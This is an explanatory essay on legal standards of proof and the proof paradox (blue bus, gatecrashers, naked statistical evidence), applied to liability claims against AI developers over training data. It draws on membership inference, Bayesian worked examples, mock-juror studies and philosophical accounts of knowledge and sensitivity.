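# When probabilistic evidence should suffice to hold an AI developer accountable

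## What does it mean to judge an AI developer on probabilities?

Courts and regulators often have to decide what happened from evidence that leaves some doubt. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a court may accept it. Some standards sound like statements of probability. In an ordinary civil lawsuit in the United States, England or Australia, for example, a claimant wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than false. Since about 1970, legal scholars have argued over whether such phrases literally refer to probabilities, and whether a high probability can ever be enough on its own to hold someone responsible.

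Much of what an outsider can learn about an AI model comes as a number, such as a test score, an error rate, or a difference between two groups of outputs. This is partly because of how developers build these systems and partly because of who holds the records.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer collects an enormous number of documents, such as web pages, books and computer code, and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, the developer usually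 trains the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers.

Training produces a file of weights. Each training document changes the weights slightly, but the file contains no list of those documents, although a model can sometimes repeat a passage word for word. To answer a question, the program calculates probabilities for the next token, usually picks one partly by chance, and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) adds that nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems. A description of the training method is therefore not enough to establish how the finished model behaves.

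Whether a particular book was in the collection is a matter of fact, and a developer that has kept its files could look it up. Outsiders rarely can, because developers seldom disclose what their training data contains, according to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026). Cen and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found developers resisting disclosure by citing trade secrets, user privacy and the cost of producing the material. All three came up in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Even a claimant who gets access may lack the computing power or experts to use it, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model by then. So outsiders try to infer what was in the training data from what the model does.

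### Three claims that rest on statistics

An author's claim that a developer trained a model on her novel concerns one past event, which either happened or did not. The usual technical tool for testing such a claim is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given item was in its training data. Most of these tests look at how much probability the model assigns to the text. Even certain proof of training would not by itself establish liability. In 2025 a US court held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models did not violate copyright law, though it treated the company's library of pirated copies differently.

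A rate claim concerns how often a model misbehaves, so statistics are the natural way to support it. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions and finds dangerous advice in 30 of the replies. The estimated rate is 3%. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US judges, describes the common 95% confidence interval as extending about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here means roughly 2% to 4%. That interval covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for whether the tester's questions resemble the ones real users ask, or whether the developer has changed the model since.

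Now suppose that one user follows a model's bad advice and ends up in hospital. The claim that the model caused the injury has two parts. General causation is whether advice of this sort can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in this instance. Specific causation requires a judgment about what would have happened without the advice, which no test of the model measures directly. *Lessons in Mathematics* (Niall, 2025), a lecture by the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a similar problem in a medical case. A man named Peterson had a heart attack while taking the painkiller Vioxx. The trial judge accepted that the drug had materially increased his risk, but the appeal court held that this did not show he would have escaped the heart attack without the drug, because his other risk factors could explain it.

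### What may follow, and how much proof it takes

The same evidence can be enough for one purpose and far too weak for another, because the consequences for a developer range from a letter of inquiry to a criminal record. In *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016), Seltzer, Canan and colleagues asked 124 US judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to express six legal standards as percentages. The table pairs the judges' average answers with the steps that an authority or a claimant might take.

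| Step | Usual test | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | For a regulator, often no more than suspicion; for a police stop, reasonable suspicion; for an arrest or search, probable cause | 42% for reasonable suspicion, 50% for probable cause |
| Ordering disclosure | Relevance to the claim, at a proportionate cost | Not asked |
| Civil damages | Preponderance of the evidence; for some claims, clear and convincing evidence | 54% and 73% |
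| Regulatory fine | Varies; often preponderance of the evidence | Not asked |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% |

Investigations can begin with little evidence because their purpose is to find more. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that a federal agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The police need more than that, but judges' estimates of the probability required for reasonable suspicion ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

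A judge can order a developer to hand over records without first deciding that the claim is probably true. Cen and colleagues propose that courts settle such disputes over AI evidence using the existing legal tests of relevance, proportionality and necessity. To reach that stage in a US federal court, a claimant must file a plausible complaint. The Supreme Court said in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that plausibility requires more than a sheer possibility but does not require probability.

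For civil damages, the usual standard in common-law countries is the preponderance of the evidence, which English and Australian lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Courts often read it as anything above 50%. The judges' average of 54% is probably due in part to the questionnaire, which offered answers in steps of five points, so a judge who meant "just over half" had to choose 50 or 55. Some claims, including fraud in many US states, require clear and convincing evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, defines this as "a firm belief or conviction" that the claim is highly probable.

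A standard of proof is all-or-nothing, whatever its level. Niall cites an Australian decision, *Malec v JC Hutton* (1990), under which a court treats a past event as certain if it finds the event more probable than not, and otherwise treats it as not having happened. A claimant who proves every point to 51% therefore recovers in full, but recovers nothing if even one point reaches only 49%. Australian judges also expect stronger evidence for graver accusations, though the civil standard nominally stays the same.

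Regulators' fines have no single standard of proof. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied the preponderance standard to formal hearings before federal agencies. In EU competition cases, the European Commission must prove the infringement to what the EU courts call the requisite legal standard, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

Criminal conviction requires the highest probability. Judges refuse to put a percentage on it because, according to Niall, doing so would mean openly accepting that some known share of convictions will be wrong. The 90% in the table therefore describes how some judges think, based on a sample gathered at training conferences, and does not bind any court. The individual figures are less certain than the general pattern, which is that the required probability rises with the seriousness of a mistake. Some theorists have turned this pattern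 into a formula.

### From a test result to a probability

These thresholds are of little use without a way to get from a piece of evidence to the probability of a claim. Suppose 1,000 novelists each suspect that a developer trained on one of their novels, and the developer really used 100 of the 1,000 novels. The base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone runs a test, is then 10%. An expert now tests all 1,000 novels. The test comes out positive for 80% of the novels the developer used (its true positive rate) and 5% of the novels the developer did not use (its false positive rate).

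| | Used in training | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Negative result | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 125 novels, 80 of which were used in training. An author who knows only that her novel is among the 125 should put the probability that it was used at 80 out of 125, or 64%. Before the test, the probability was 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Statisticians call the probability before considering the evidence (10%) the prior probability and the probability afterwards (64%) the posterior probability.

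The same result comes more quickly from odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive result here, it is 80% divided by 5%, which is 16. Bayes' rule, as Kaye and Stern set it out, then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 16 to 9, which is a probability of 16/25, or 64% again. That would meet the standard for ordinary civil damages, if the standard requires only a probability above 50%, but it would be well below the judges' figures for fraud or crime.

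A positive test result multiplies the odds of an event by the same amount whatever the starting odds, so a rare event stays doubtful even after a good test. *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019), a guide for English barristers from the Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy, gives an example of 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill. The test detects 8 of those 10 and wrongly gives a positive result for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only about 7% of the 107 people who test positive are ill.

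Experts tend to be asked for a test's false positive rate, but that rate alone is not enough to show how likely a positive result is to be correct. Suppose the test on the novels caught only 20 of the 100 that the developer used, while still wrongly picking out 45 others. Its false positive rate would be the same 5%, but the probability that a novel it picked out had been used would now be 20 in 65, about 31%. Kaye and Stern note that, for forensic tests generally, a positive result gives weaker support if the test misses most true cases.

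In a real dispute, unlike in the table, the court is not given the base rate. Kaye and Stern describe the prior as resting on a subjective judgment of the other evidence and the background. Frequentist statisticians prefer not to assign a probability to a single past event, because they understand probability as how often something happens over many repetitions. Bayesians understand it as a degree of belief, so they can assign one. Estimating the error rates also requires trying the test on works known to be in or out of the training data, which is why *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data.

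### Why the dispute is about kinds of evidence

Courtroom evidence is uncertain even when no statistics are involved. Seltzer and colleagues recount a robbery in Washington, D.C., in which the only evidence against a juvenile was the victim's identification. She put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The trial court found him guilty, and in 2004 the appeal court reversed the finding by two votes to one, partly because earlier surveys had shown that few judges would convict at that level. The dissenting judge thought that putting numbers on the criminal standard was "a search for fool's gold". But a witness who gives no number can also be mistaken, documents can be forged, and server logs can be incomplete.

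Any of this evidence has a likelihood ratio, in principle. Kaye and Stern give the example of type A blood found at a crime scene and a defendant who, like 42% of the population, has type A. The match is certain if the blood is his and has a 42% chance if it came from someone else, so it multiplies the odds that the blood is his by about 2.4. That raises the probability to 70% if the odds were even beforehand, but only to about 19% if they were 1 to 10. Legislators have written the rules of evidence in similar terms. Niall points out that under Victoria's Evidence Act, evidence is relevant if it could rationally affect the assessment of how probable a disputed fact is.

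Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether a standard of proof is itself a probability, and so whether any evidence is enough if it makes the probability high enough. Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof is, or should be, a threshold of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the idea to the early days of probability theory and reports that it remains a minority view among legal scholars. Niall takes the position more common among judges. He holds that a court must actually be persuaded about the case before it, and that a finding drawn from population data might be defensible but still lack the authority a judgment needs.

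The two camps disagree most sharply over naked statistical evidence, which shows how common something is in a group but includes nothing specific to the case at hand. Suppose one author can show only that the developer trained on 64% of her publisher's novels. Another has a former employee who remembers loading his book into the training set, and the judge thinks the employee is 64% likely to be right. A strict legal probabilist would treat the two authors alike, but many judges would compensate only the author with the witness.

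## Why can a high probability of liability seem insufficient?

Judges refused to hold defendants liable on probability alone long before anyone sued over training data. The best-known refusal came from Massachusetts in 1945. Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop at about one in the morning when she swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. The bus did not stop, and she could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving at 12:45 on a thirty-minute run that included Main Street, so one of its buses should have been on the route at one o'clock.

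The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945), writing for the state's highest court, upheld the order. He reasoned that private and chartered buses could also use the street, so the evidence showed at most that "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, which was not enough. A claimant has to produce an "actual belief" in the mind of the court. He borrowed an example from an earlier Massachusetts case: even if most of this year's cars are coloured, a court may not find that a particular undescribed car was coloured and not black.

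Nobody in Smith's case gave a numerical probability, and the timetable was at least evidence about that street at that hour. Scholars have since invented cases in which exact figures are the only evidence a court has.

### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

Laurence Tribe, an American law professor, turned Smith's accident into the blue bus problem in 1971. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, gives a common version. A bus hits a car late at night, and the driver can prove only that the bus was blue. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's blue buses, the Red Bus Company runs the other 20%, and no other company had buses nearby. Nobody disputes the negligence or the injury. The Blue Bus Company is 80% likely to be responsible, yet Schauer expects the overwhelming majority of American courts would reject the driver's claim.

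*Causality and Association* (2007) describes a similar puzzle about a company that runs 75% of the taxis. Lord Mackay, a senior British judge, rejected this use of "bare" statistics, largely because the company would have to pay in every such case, including the quarter it was not responsible for.

The gatecrasher example comes from *The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977), which imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 50.1%, which is just enough for liability if the civil standard means "above 50%". Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" for A to lose on that basis. The organisers could also use the same argument against every other spectator, and so collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already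 paid.

The American law professor Charles Nesson gave a criminal example in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979). Twenty-five identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard. A distant witness sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden prisoner then rejoins the rest. The probability that any one of them is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96%, which is higher than the 90% that US judges gave on average for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nesson was attacking laws that let juries infer one fact from another that usually goes with it, for example that heroin found on a defendant had entered the country illegally. He argued that the criminal standard forbids any unassisted "leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt in a specific case".

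The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, Ross describes a riot in which people carry 100 televisions out of a shop, 99 of them stolen and one paid for. The shop gave its one customer no receipt. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the televisions. The probability that he is a thief is 99%, but on a common view it would still be wrong to convict him.

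### The proof paradox

These cases make up the proof paradox. For the blue bus it consists of three statements:

1. A civil claimant should win if the evidence makes her claim more than 50% probable.
2. The evidence makes it 80% probable that the Blue Bus Company's bus hit the claimant, and nothing else is in dispute.
3. The claimant should not win on this evidence alone.

Each statement is plausible, but statements 1 and 2 together imply that the claimant should win, and statement 3 implies the opposite. At least one of the three must therefore be false. The same conflict arises in the prison yard case if the civil standard is replaced with whatever probability amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

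Cohen rejected statement 1. In ordinary probability theory, the chances of a claim and its opposite add up to one, so a defendant's case gets weaker as the claimant's gets stronger. Cohen wanted a measure that rates the strength of each side's case separately. Spalding's requirement of actual belief also separates the standard of proof from the odds, though it doesn't settle which evidence can reasonably produce belief.

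Other writers keep the 50% threshold and reject statement 3. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, pointed out that a conviction based on an eyewitness may carry the same 4% risk of error as one in the prison yard case, though the risk is less visible. He concluded that the rule in Smith's case reflects "squeamishness" about knowing the risk. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, grants that statistics may never give a jury knowledge of guilt, but doubts that a jury needs knowledge, and stresses the harm mistaken verdicts do to victims. The arithmetic supports these writers. If 100 accidents like the blue bus come to court, and the company really caused 80 of them, a court that always finds for the claimant decides 80 correctly, while one that always refuses decides only 20 correctly.

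Statement 2 is the hardest to deny for the blue bus, but its equivalent for the gatecrashers is easier to dispute. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that the rodeo's organisers must accuse A of a particular unlawful entry. There were 501 such entries, and the chance that any given one was A's is 1 in 1,000. He compares A with a man who admits to one of ten burglaries but will not say which. The comparison is strained because A came in only once, so the organisers can point to that entry and ask whether A paid for it. Schauer accepts that his argument does not apply to the blue bus, where the accident is known and only the owner of the bus is in doubt.

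### What mock jurors do with the same 80%

The paradox rests on an intuition that the psychologist Gary Wells measured in 1992. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reproduces much of his material. In the scenario, a colour-blind woman, Mrs Prob, sees a bus run over her dog on a road that only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use. She sues the Blue Bus Company. Wells gave groups of mock jurors different evidence and asked each group for a verdict and the probability that a blue bus was responsible.

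One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road where a bus had killed a dog. Another group heard from a weigh station attendant, about ten minutes' drive from the accident, who had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the dog died. The company's lawyer showed that the attendant's entries were wrong 20% of the time. On average, both groups put the probability that the company's bus killed the dog at about 80%, but 8.2% of the traffic group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the group that heard about the log.

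Wells then tested evidence from tyre tracks. In one version, an official compared prints from the dog with the buses of both companies and testified that they matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In a second version, the official used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time and added that he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. Jurors were much readier to find against the company when they heard the official's belief. *평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향* gives figures for the first version. Most jurors put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%, but some put it at 50%, so the average was about 70%. About 20% of the jurors found the company liable. Jurors who thought the chances were even were right to reject the claim, but most put the probability well above a half, so many must have rejected a claim they thought probably true. Professional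 training does not seem to remove the pattern. According to *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence*, Wells also questioned trial judges, and most of them divided the cases in the same way.

Later researchers have replicated the gap but have had more difficulty explaining it. In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) replicated it and tested whether people prefer to rely on another person's judgment. They had a computer program deliver the conclusion about the bus, and, as Tripp recounts, mock jurors accepted it as readily as they accepted a human witness. This matters for claims against AI developers because software that reports "this book was in the training data" may persuade people who would reject the same probability as a bare percentage. In other experiments, adding a witness who was discredited under cross-examination changed the verdicts but not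 the probability estimates.

Spelling out the legal standard has not closed the gap either. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, found that mock jurors set the civil standard aside even when both the standard and the evidence were clear and precise. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock trial to test whether defining the standard as 51% would help, but they still struggled with probabilistic evidence. Participants judged imaginary cases on a screen, without jury deliberation, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real trials, though the direction of the effect is harder to dismiss.

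### What makes evidence naked?

The 80% share of the traffic is naked statistical evidence because it includes nothing about the accident itself, unlike the tyre tracks, which the official took from the dead dog.

The tracks and the log are equally strong evidence. In Tripp's version each company owns ten buses, and the tracks match eight of the blue ones and two of the grey ones. A match is therefore four times as probable if a blue bus was responsible, a likelihood ratio of 4. The attendant writes "blue" for 80% of blue buses and 20% of grey ones, which also gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If blue and grey buses were equally likely before this evidence, either piece raises the probability that a blue bus was responsible to 80%. Yet most mock jurors accepted the log and rejected the tracks, so they can't have been objecting only to statistics about groups.

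Eyewitness testimony makes it harder to explain why statistical evidence seems insufficient, because a witness can have a known error rate. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* compares two spectators at a rodeo. A police officer says he saw Alice climb the fence, and careful testing has shown that his reports of this kind are right about 90% of the time. The only evidence against Bob is that 900 of the 1,000 people in the seats did not pay. The probability is 90% for both, but a court would normally find against Alice alone. Yet the officer's 90% is also a statistic, based on how often he was right on other occasions, just as Bob's is based on how other spectators behaved.

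One way to tell the two cases apart is to remove the numbers and see what evidence remains. Without the 90%, an officer still says he saw Alice on the fence, but without the 900 in 1,000, we know only that Bob went to a rodeo.

DNA evidence barely passes this test. Ross describes a "cold hit", in which the victim of an assault in a park cannot describe the attacker, but DNA from the scene matches someone whose profile is on file for an unrelated reason. A forensic scientist puts the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in ten million. The probability that the suspect is innocent is a different number, because it also depends on how many other people could have left the sample. Without the scientist's figure, there is still a match between this person and this crime scene, but it means very little without knowing how rare the profile is. A match on type A blood, which is common, is weak evidence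 of the same kind. Ross reports no legal consensus on whether a cold hit alone can be enough.

These cases make it hard to separate statistical evidence firmly from other evidence. Ross finds no clear statement in the literature of what makes evidence statistical, and Krauss lists several scholars who think the distinction is mistaken. Krauss also cites the US judge Richard Posner, who said that all evidence is probabilistic and that statistical evidence is merely explicitly so. The word "naked" is still useful if it means that only membership of a group links this defendant to this event.

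### A hypothetical: the 90% crawl

A claim against an AI developer could be naked in this sense. In a hypothetical case, the 90% crawl, a developer admits that it trained a model on 90% of the pages in a public web crawl, a bulk download of pages from across the internet. A program picked the pages at random. An author's page is in the crawl, but no record shows which pages the program picked, and nobody has tested the model for traces of the author's page. Suppose that training on the page without permission would be unlawful, so the only dispute is whether the developer used it.

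The probability that the program picked the author's page is 90%. If the civil standard is a probability above 50%, she has easily proved her claim. The probability also exceeds the 73% that judges, on average, gave as the threshold for clear and convincing evidence. Under the rule in Smith's case, however, she probably loses. The admission is good evidence about the developer, but without the percentage she can show only that the program could have picked her page. Mock jurors might well side with the developer too. According to an Oxford University Press blog post about a blue bus case in which the company has 90% of the buses, most people in studies of such cases would not make the company pay.

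So the 90% crawl reproduces the paradox, but it differs from the older cases in who would pay for the mistakes.

| Case | Probability | What nobody knows | If every such claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatecrashers | 50.1% | Whether this spectator paid | 499 people who paid have to pay again |
| Blue bus | 80% | Whose bus it was | The company pays for every accident and caused four in five |
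| 90% crawl | 90% | Whether the program picked this page | The developer pays for every page and used nine in ten |

Much of the injustice in Cohen's example comes from making the 499 honest spectators pay. The crawl has no innocent defendants, since the developer did wrong nine times in ten. If it paid every author the same amount, it would pay about 11% more than it owed. That is still the unfairness that troubled Lord Mackay, but it is much smaller than in Cohen's example.

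The two percentages also have different origins. The spectators decided whether to climb the fence, so evidence about A, such as that he came with friends who all paid, could change the 50.1%. Cohen later restated the example so that the organisers choose their defendant at random from the seats, which makes the 50.1% apply to whoever they choose. In the crawl, the developer's own program chose pages at random. Every page, whether a poem or a tax form, had the same 90% chance of being used, so the developer cannot argue that this page belongs to a group it used less often.

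The two cases also differ in which side lacks records. The rodeo's organisers, who are suing, could have issued tickets. In the crawl case, the defendant is the one without records, which bears on who should carry the burden of proof.

Schauer's objection to the gatecrashers does not apply to an author with one page, since she names both the page and the developer, but it does affect an author with many. If she has twenty pages in the crawl, the developer probably used about 18 of them and almost certainly used more than half. Yet the probability that it used any particular page she names is still only 90%. Schauer discusses a driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes on a road with a 65-mile-an-hour limit. She must have been speeding somewhere, and he suspects that most people would let the police prosecute her without saying where. A court that accepted this reasoning could order the developer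 to pay the author for 18 pages without finding that it had used any particular one.

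## What might statistical evidence lack?

Mock jurors who refuse to make the bus company pay usually accept that its bus was probably responsible. Anyone who thinks these jurors are right has to identify something other than probability that the evidence lacks. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several candidates, which lead to different results for AI developers. Two claims illustrate the differences. In the 90% crawl, the author's only evidence is the developer's admission that it trained on a random 90% of the pages. In the second claim, the novelist discussed earlier has a positive membership test, which makes it 64% likely that the developer used her novel.

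### A causal link to the event

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagined Betty Smith's accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. The victim saw only that a taxi forced her off the road. Thomson suggests that people want evidence with a causal connection to what happened. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain his report. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening that became a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. If a drunk driver had crashed a red taxi four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident.

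Thomson has to explain why a causal connection matters, since it need not make the claim any more probable. She starts with a lottery in which Alfred knows that Bert has bought five of the 100 tickets, so Bert is 95% likely to lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred did not know that he would, and he would wrong Bert by telling him "I know you will lose" and urging him to throw the tickets away. Alice does know that Bertha will lose, because she knows that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's only stub before the draw, which guarantees the loss. Thomson compares a jury to someone who says "I know", except that the jury's words lead directly to a penalty. If the jury relies on proportions alone, she says, it is "just luck for the jury" when its verdict is true.

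Martin Smith objects in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) that courts can act properly without a causal connection between the evidence and the fact it is used to prove. He imagines a witness who blames a Blue Bus Company bus for an accident, but who is lying to damage the company. The accident did not cause her testimony, yet if nobody challenges her, a court does nothing wrong by believing her. Thomson's account of the standards of proof can answer this objection. She writes that a civil jury must think it more probable than not that it has facts that guarantee the defendant's guilt, and that a criminal jury must be sure of this beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that reasonably believes a liar meets that condition, even though it doesn't have such facts.

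A positive membership test has the connection Thomson looks for. Training on a novel tends to raise the probability the model assigns to its text, so the training would explain the result, much as a taxi being red explains a witness's report that it was red. It is less clear whether the 90% crawl has this connection, because Thomson insists that numbers can have it too. In her example, a job applicant claims that an organisation rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the imbalance and the rejection.

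The author could argue along the same lines that one decision, to train on 90% of the crawl, explains both the 90% figure and the use of her page. The developer would reply that its decision left every page to a random draw, and that she has no evidence about the draw. The developer probably has the better reading of Thomson. An employer who intends to discriminate targets people like the applicant, whereas the developer's decision made the author's page no likelier to be picked than the pages the program skipped.

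### Would the evidence have been the same anyway?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, also start from lotteries, but they reject Thomson's causal theory of knowledge, as they say nearly everyone now does. Suppose you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you have heard nothing. You do not know that you have lost. Now suppose your ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and you have looked for its number in the newspaper and not found it. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you have won is again one in a million, but this time you know that you have lost.

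They explain the difference by asking what you would have believed if you had won. The newspaper would probably have printed your number, and you would have changed your mind, but the odds would have been the same. They call a belief sensitive if you would most probably not have held it had it been false. A finding based on market share fails this test, because the Blue Bus Company would have had the same share if another company's bus had caused the accident. A reasonably reliable witness would probably have given different testimony in that case.

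Smith gives counterexamples in both directions. In one, a witness sees a blue bus and truthfully says so, but she has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever she had seen. Her evidence is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge may properly rely on it. In the other, one of the 99 looters stole his television on impulse when he saw the looting. Had he not stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and the police would not have caught him carrying it. The evidence against him is therefore sensitive, but a court still should not convict him on it. Smith adds that a court cannot tell whether such evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether the man is guilty, so sensitivity cannot guide the decision.

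Enoch and colleagues anticipated the problem of bad witnesses, whom lawyers discredit by showing that they would have said the same thing even if it were false. They claim only that good testimony is sensitive, while even good statistical evidence is not. This answers the case of the witness with a grudge but not that of the impulsive looter, which shows that good statistical evidence is sometimes sensitive. Smith allows that a version built around the best cases of each kind of evidence might work.

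A sensitivity requirement would rule out the crawl claim, because the developer would have admitted to crawling 90% of the pages whether or not its program had picked this one. A positive membership test would meet the requirement, since 95% of unused novels test negative. But sensitivity ignores the base rate. If the developer had used one novel in 100 instead of one in ten, a positive result would be just as sensitive, even though the probability that the developer used the novel would be only about 14%. Sensitivity could therefore supplement a probability threshold but not replace one.

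### What people would do if courts accepted the numbers

Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should value sensitivity or knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. The courts in one convict only when they know that the accused is guilty. The courts in the other have no such scruple but convict fewer innocent people. They regard choosing the first system as a fetish, and they discuss the charge of "knowledge fetishism" again in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

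Their legal argument is about incentives. They adapt it from Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why criminal courts don't consider evidence of bad character when deciding whether to convict. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98% of the crowd are climbing in and courts convict on that figure, John will be found guilty even if he buys a ticket, so he might as well climb. The law deters him only if he can truthfully say, "If I do not do it, they will not punish me", which is the sensitivity condition applied before the act.

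The incentive argument covers fewer cases than the intuition against statistical evidence does. Ross points out that a would-be attacker doesn't know whether his DNA will match a sample, so he still has something to lose if courts rely on DNA evidence. He adds that people who expect courts to rely on statistics can protect themselves, for example by keeping a receipt or fitting buses with GPS trackers. Enoch and colleagues accept that the law has no reason to distrust statistical evidence where the incentives do not support excluding it.

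In the crawl case, the incentives favour accepting the author's claim. John cannot change what the crowd does, but the developer chooses what percentage of the crawl to train on. If courts always refused such claims, a developer could train on 99% of a crawl, throw away the list of pages and pay nothing. If courts accepted them, the developer would have a reason to keep the list, which could clear it of liability for the pages it had skipped. But above the 50% threshold it would owe money for every page in the crawl, so using 51% would cost as much as using 90%, and it would do best either to take the whole crawl or to stay just under half. This is a reason to adjust the damages, but only a weak reason to refuse them. The membership test doesn't create this problem, because leaving a novel out lowers the chance of a positive result from 80% to 5%.

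### A right to be judged on knowledge

Sarah Moss, an American philosopher, defends the view that Enoch and colleagues reject. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), in a passage that Krauss quotes, she argues that a conviction must rest on "nothing less than knowledge", and that the accused has a right to this. She also holds that statistics alone cannot give a jury this knowledge. Civil cases seem to need less than knowledge, but according to Ross, Moss thinks that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts, so a civil jury must know that the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable. To know that, the jury must rule out certain possibilities of error, and she argues that it often cannot do so from statistics.

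Convincing liars are a problem here too. Nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicts an innocent man on excellent but mistaken testimony has violated his right, however careful it was. Moss could accept this and say that the man has suffered an injustice for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann thinks requiring courts to have knowledge is too demanding, and suggests that the evidence need only raise the probability that the court knows. Ross doubts that this would exclude statistical evidence, which might also make knowledge more likely.

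The dispute then is over whether the right exists. Krauss, who doubts that juries need knowledge, objects that Moss gives no good reason to believe it does. Enoch and colleagues leave open the argument that properly blaming someone may require knowledge and that a verdict may be a way of blaming, but they think too much of it remains to be worked out. The argument would in any case fit a criminal conviction better than an order to pay damages.

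On a plain reading of the civil version, the crawl author should win. The court does not know that the developer used her page, but it seems to know from the developer's own admission that this is 90% likely. Moss can avoid this result only by requiring the court to take seriously the chance that this page is an exception. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account does depend on a moral norm that, roughly, people should keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistic. That norm is about fairness to people, and it does not obviously apply to a random selection of web pages. The novelist's position is weaker because her 64% depends on a base rate of one in ten, which a real court would have to estimate, so the court may not even know that her claim is probable.

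### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's own proposal relies on a different feature of lotteries. If your ticket wins against odds of a million to one, you will be surprised, but your win needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win. If you see that your ticket's numbers do not match and later learn that you won, something must have gone wrong, such as a misprint or a trick of the light. Smith says that evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes that no court should find against a defendant without normic support.

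The normic support test separates the standard cases. If a witness says the bus was blue when it was red, she must have been lying or hallucinating, or perhaps another company had copied the logo. If the only evidence is that 90% of the buses are blue, the bus could have been one of the others without any such explanation. The test applies whether or not the finding is true, which avoids the problem of the lying witness. Evidence that would otherwise pass does not fail because it includes a percentage. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz responsible for a truck that bore its logo, where Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks with that logo. Smith thinks the logo gave normic support, so the case does not show that statistics alone suffice.

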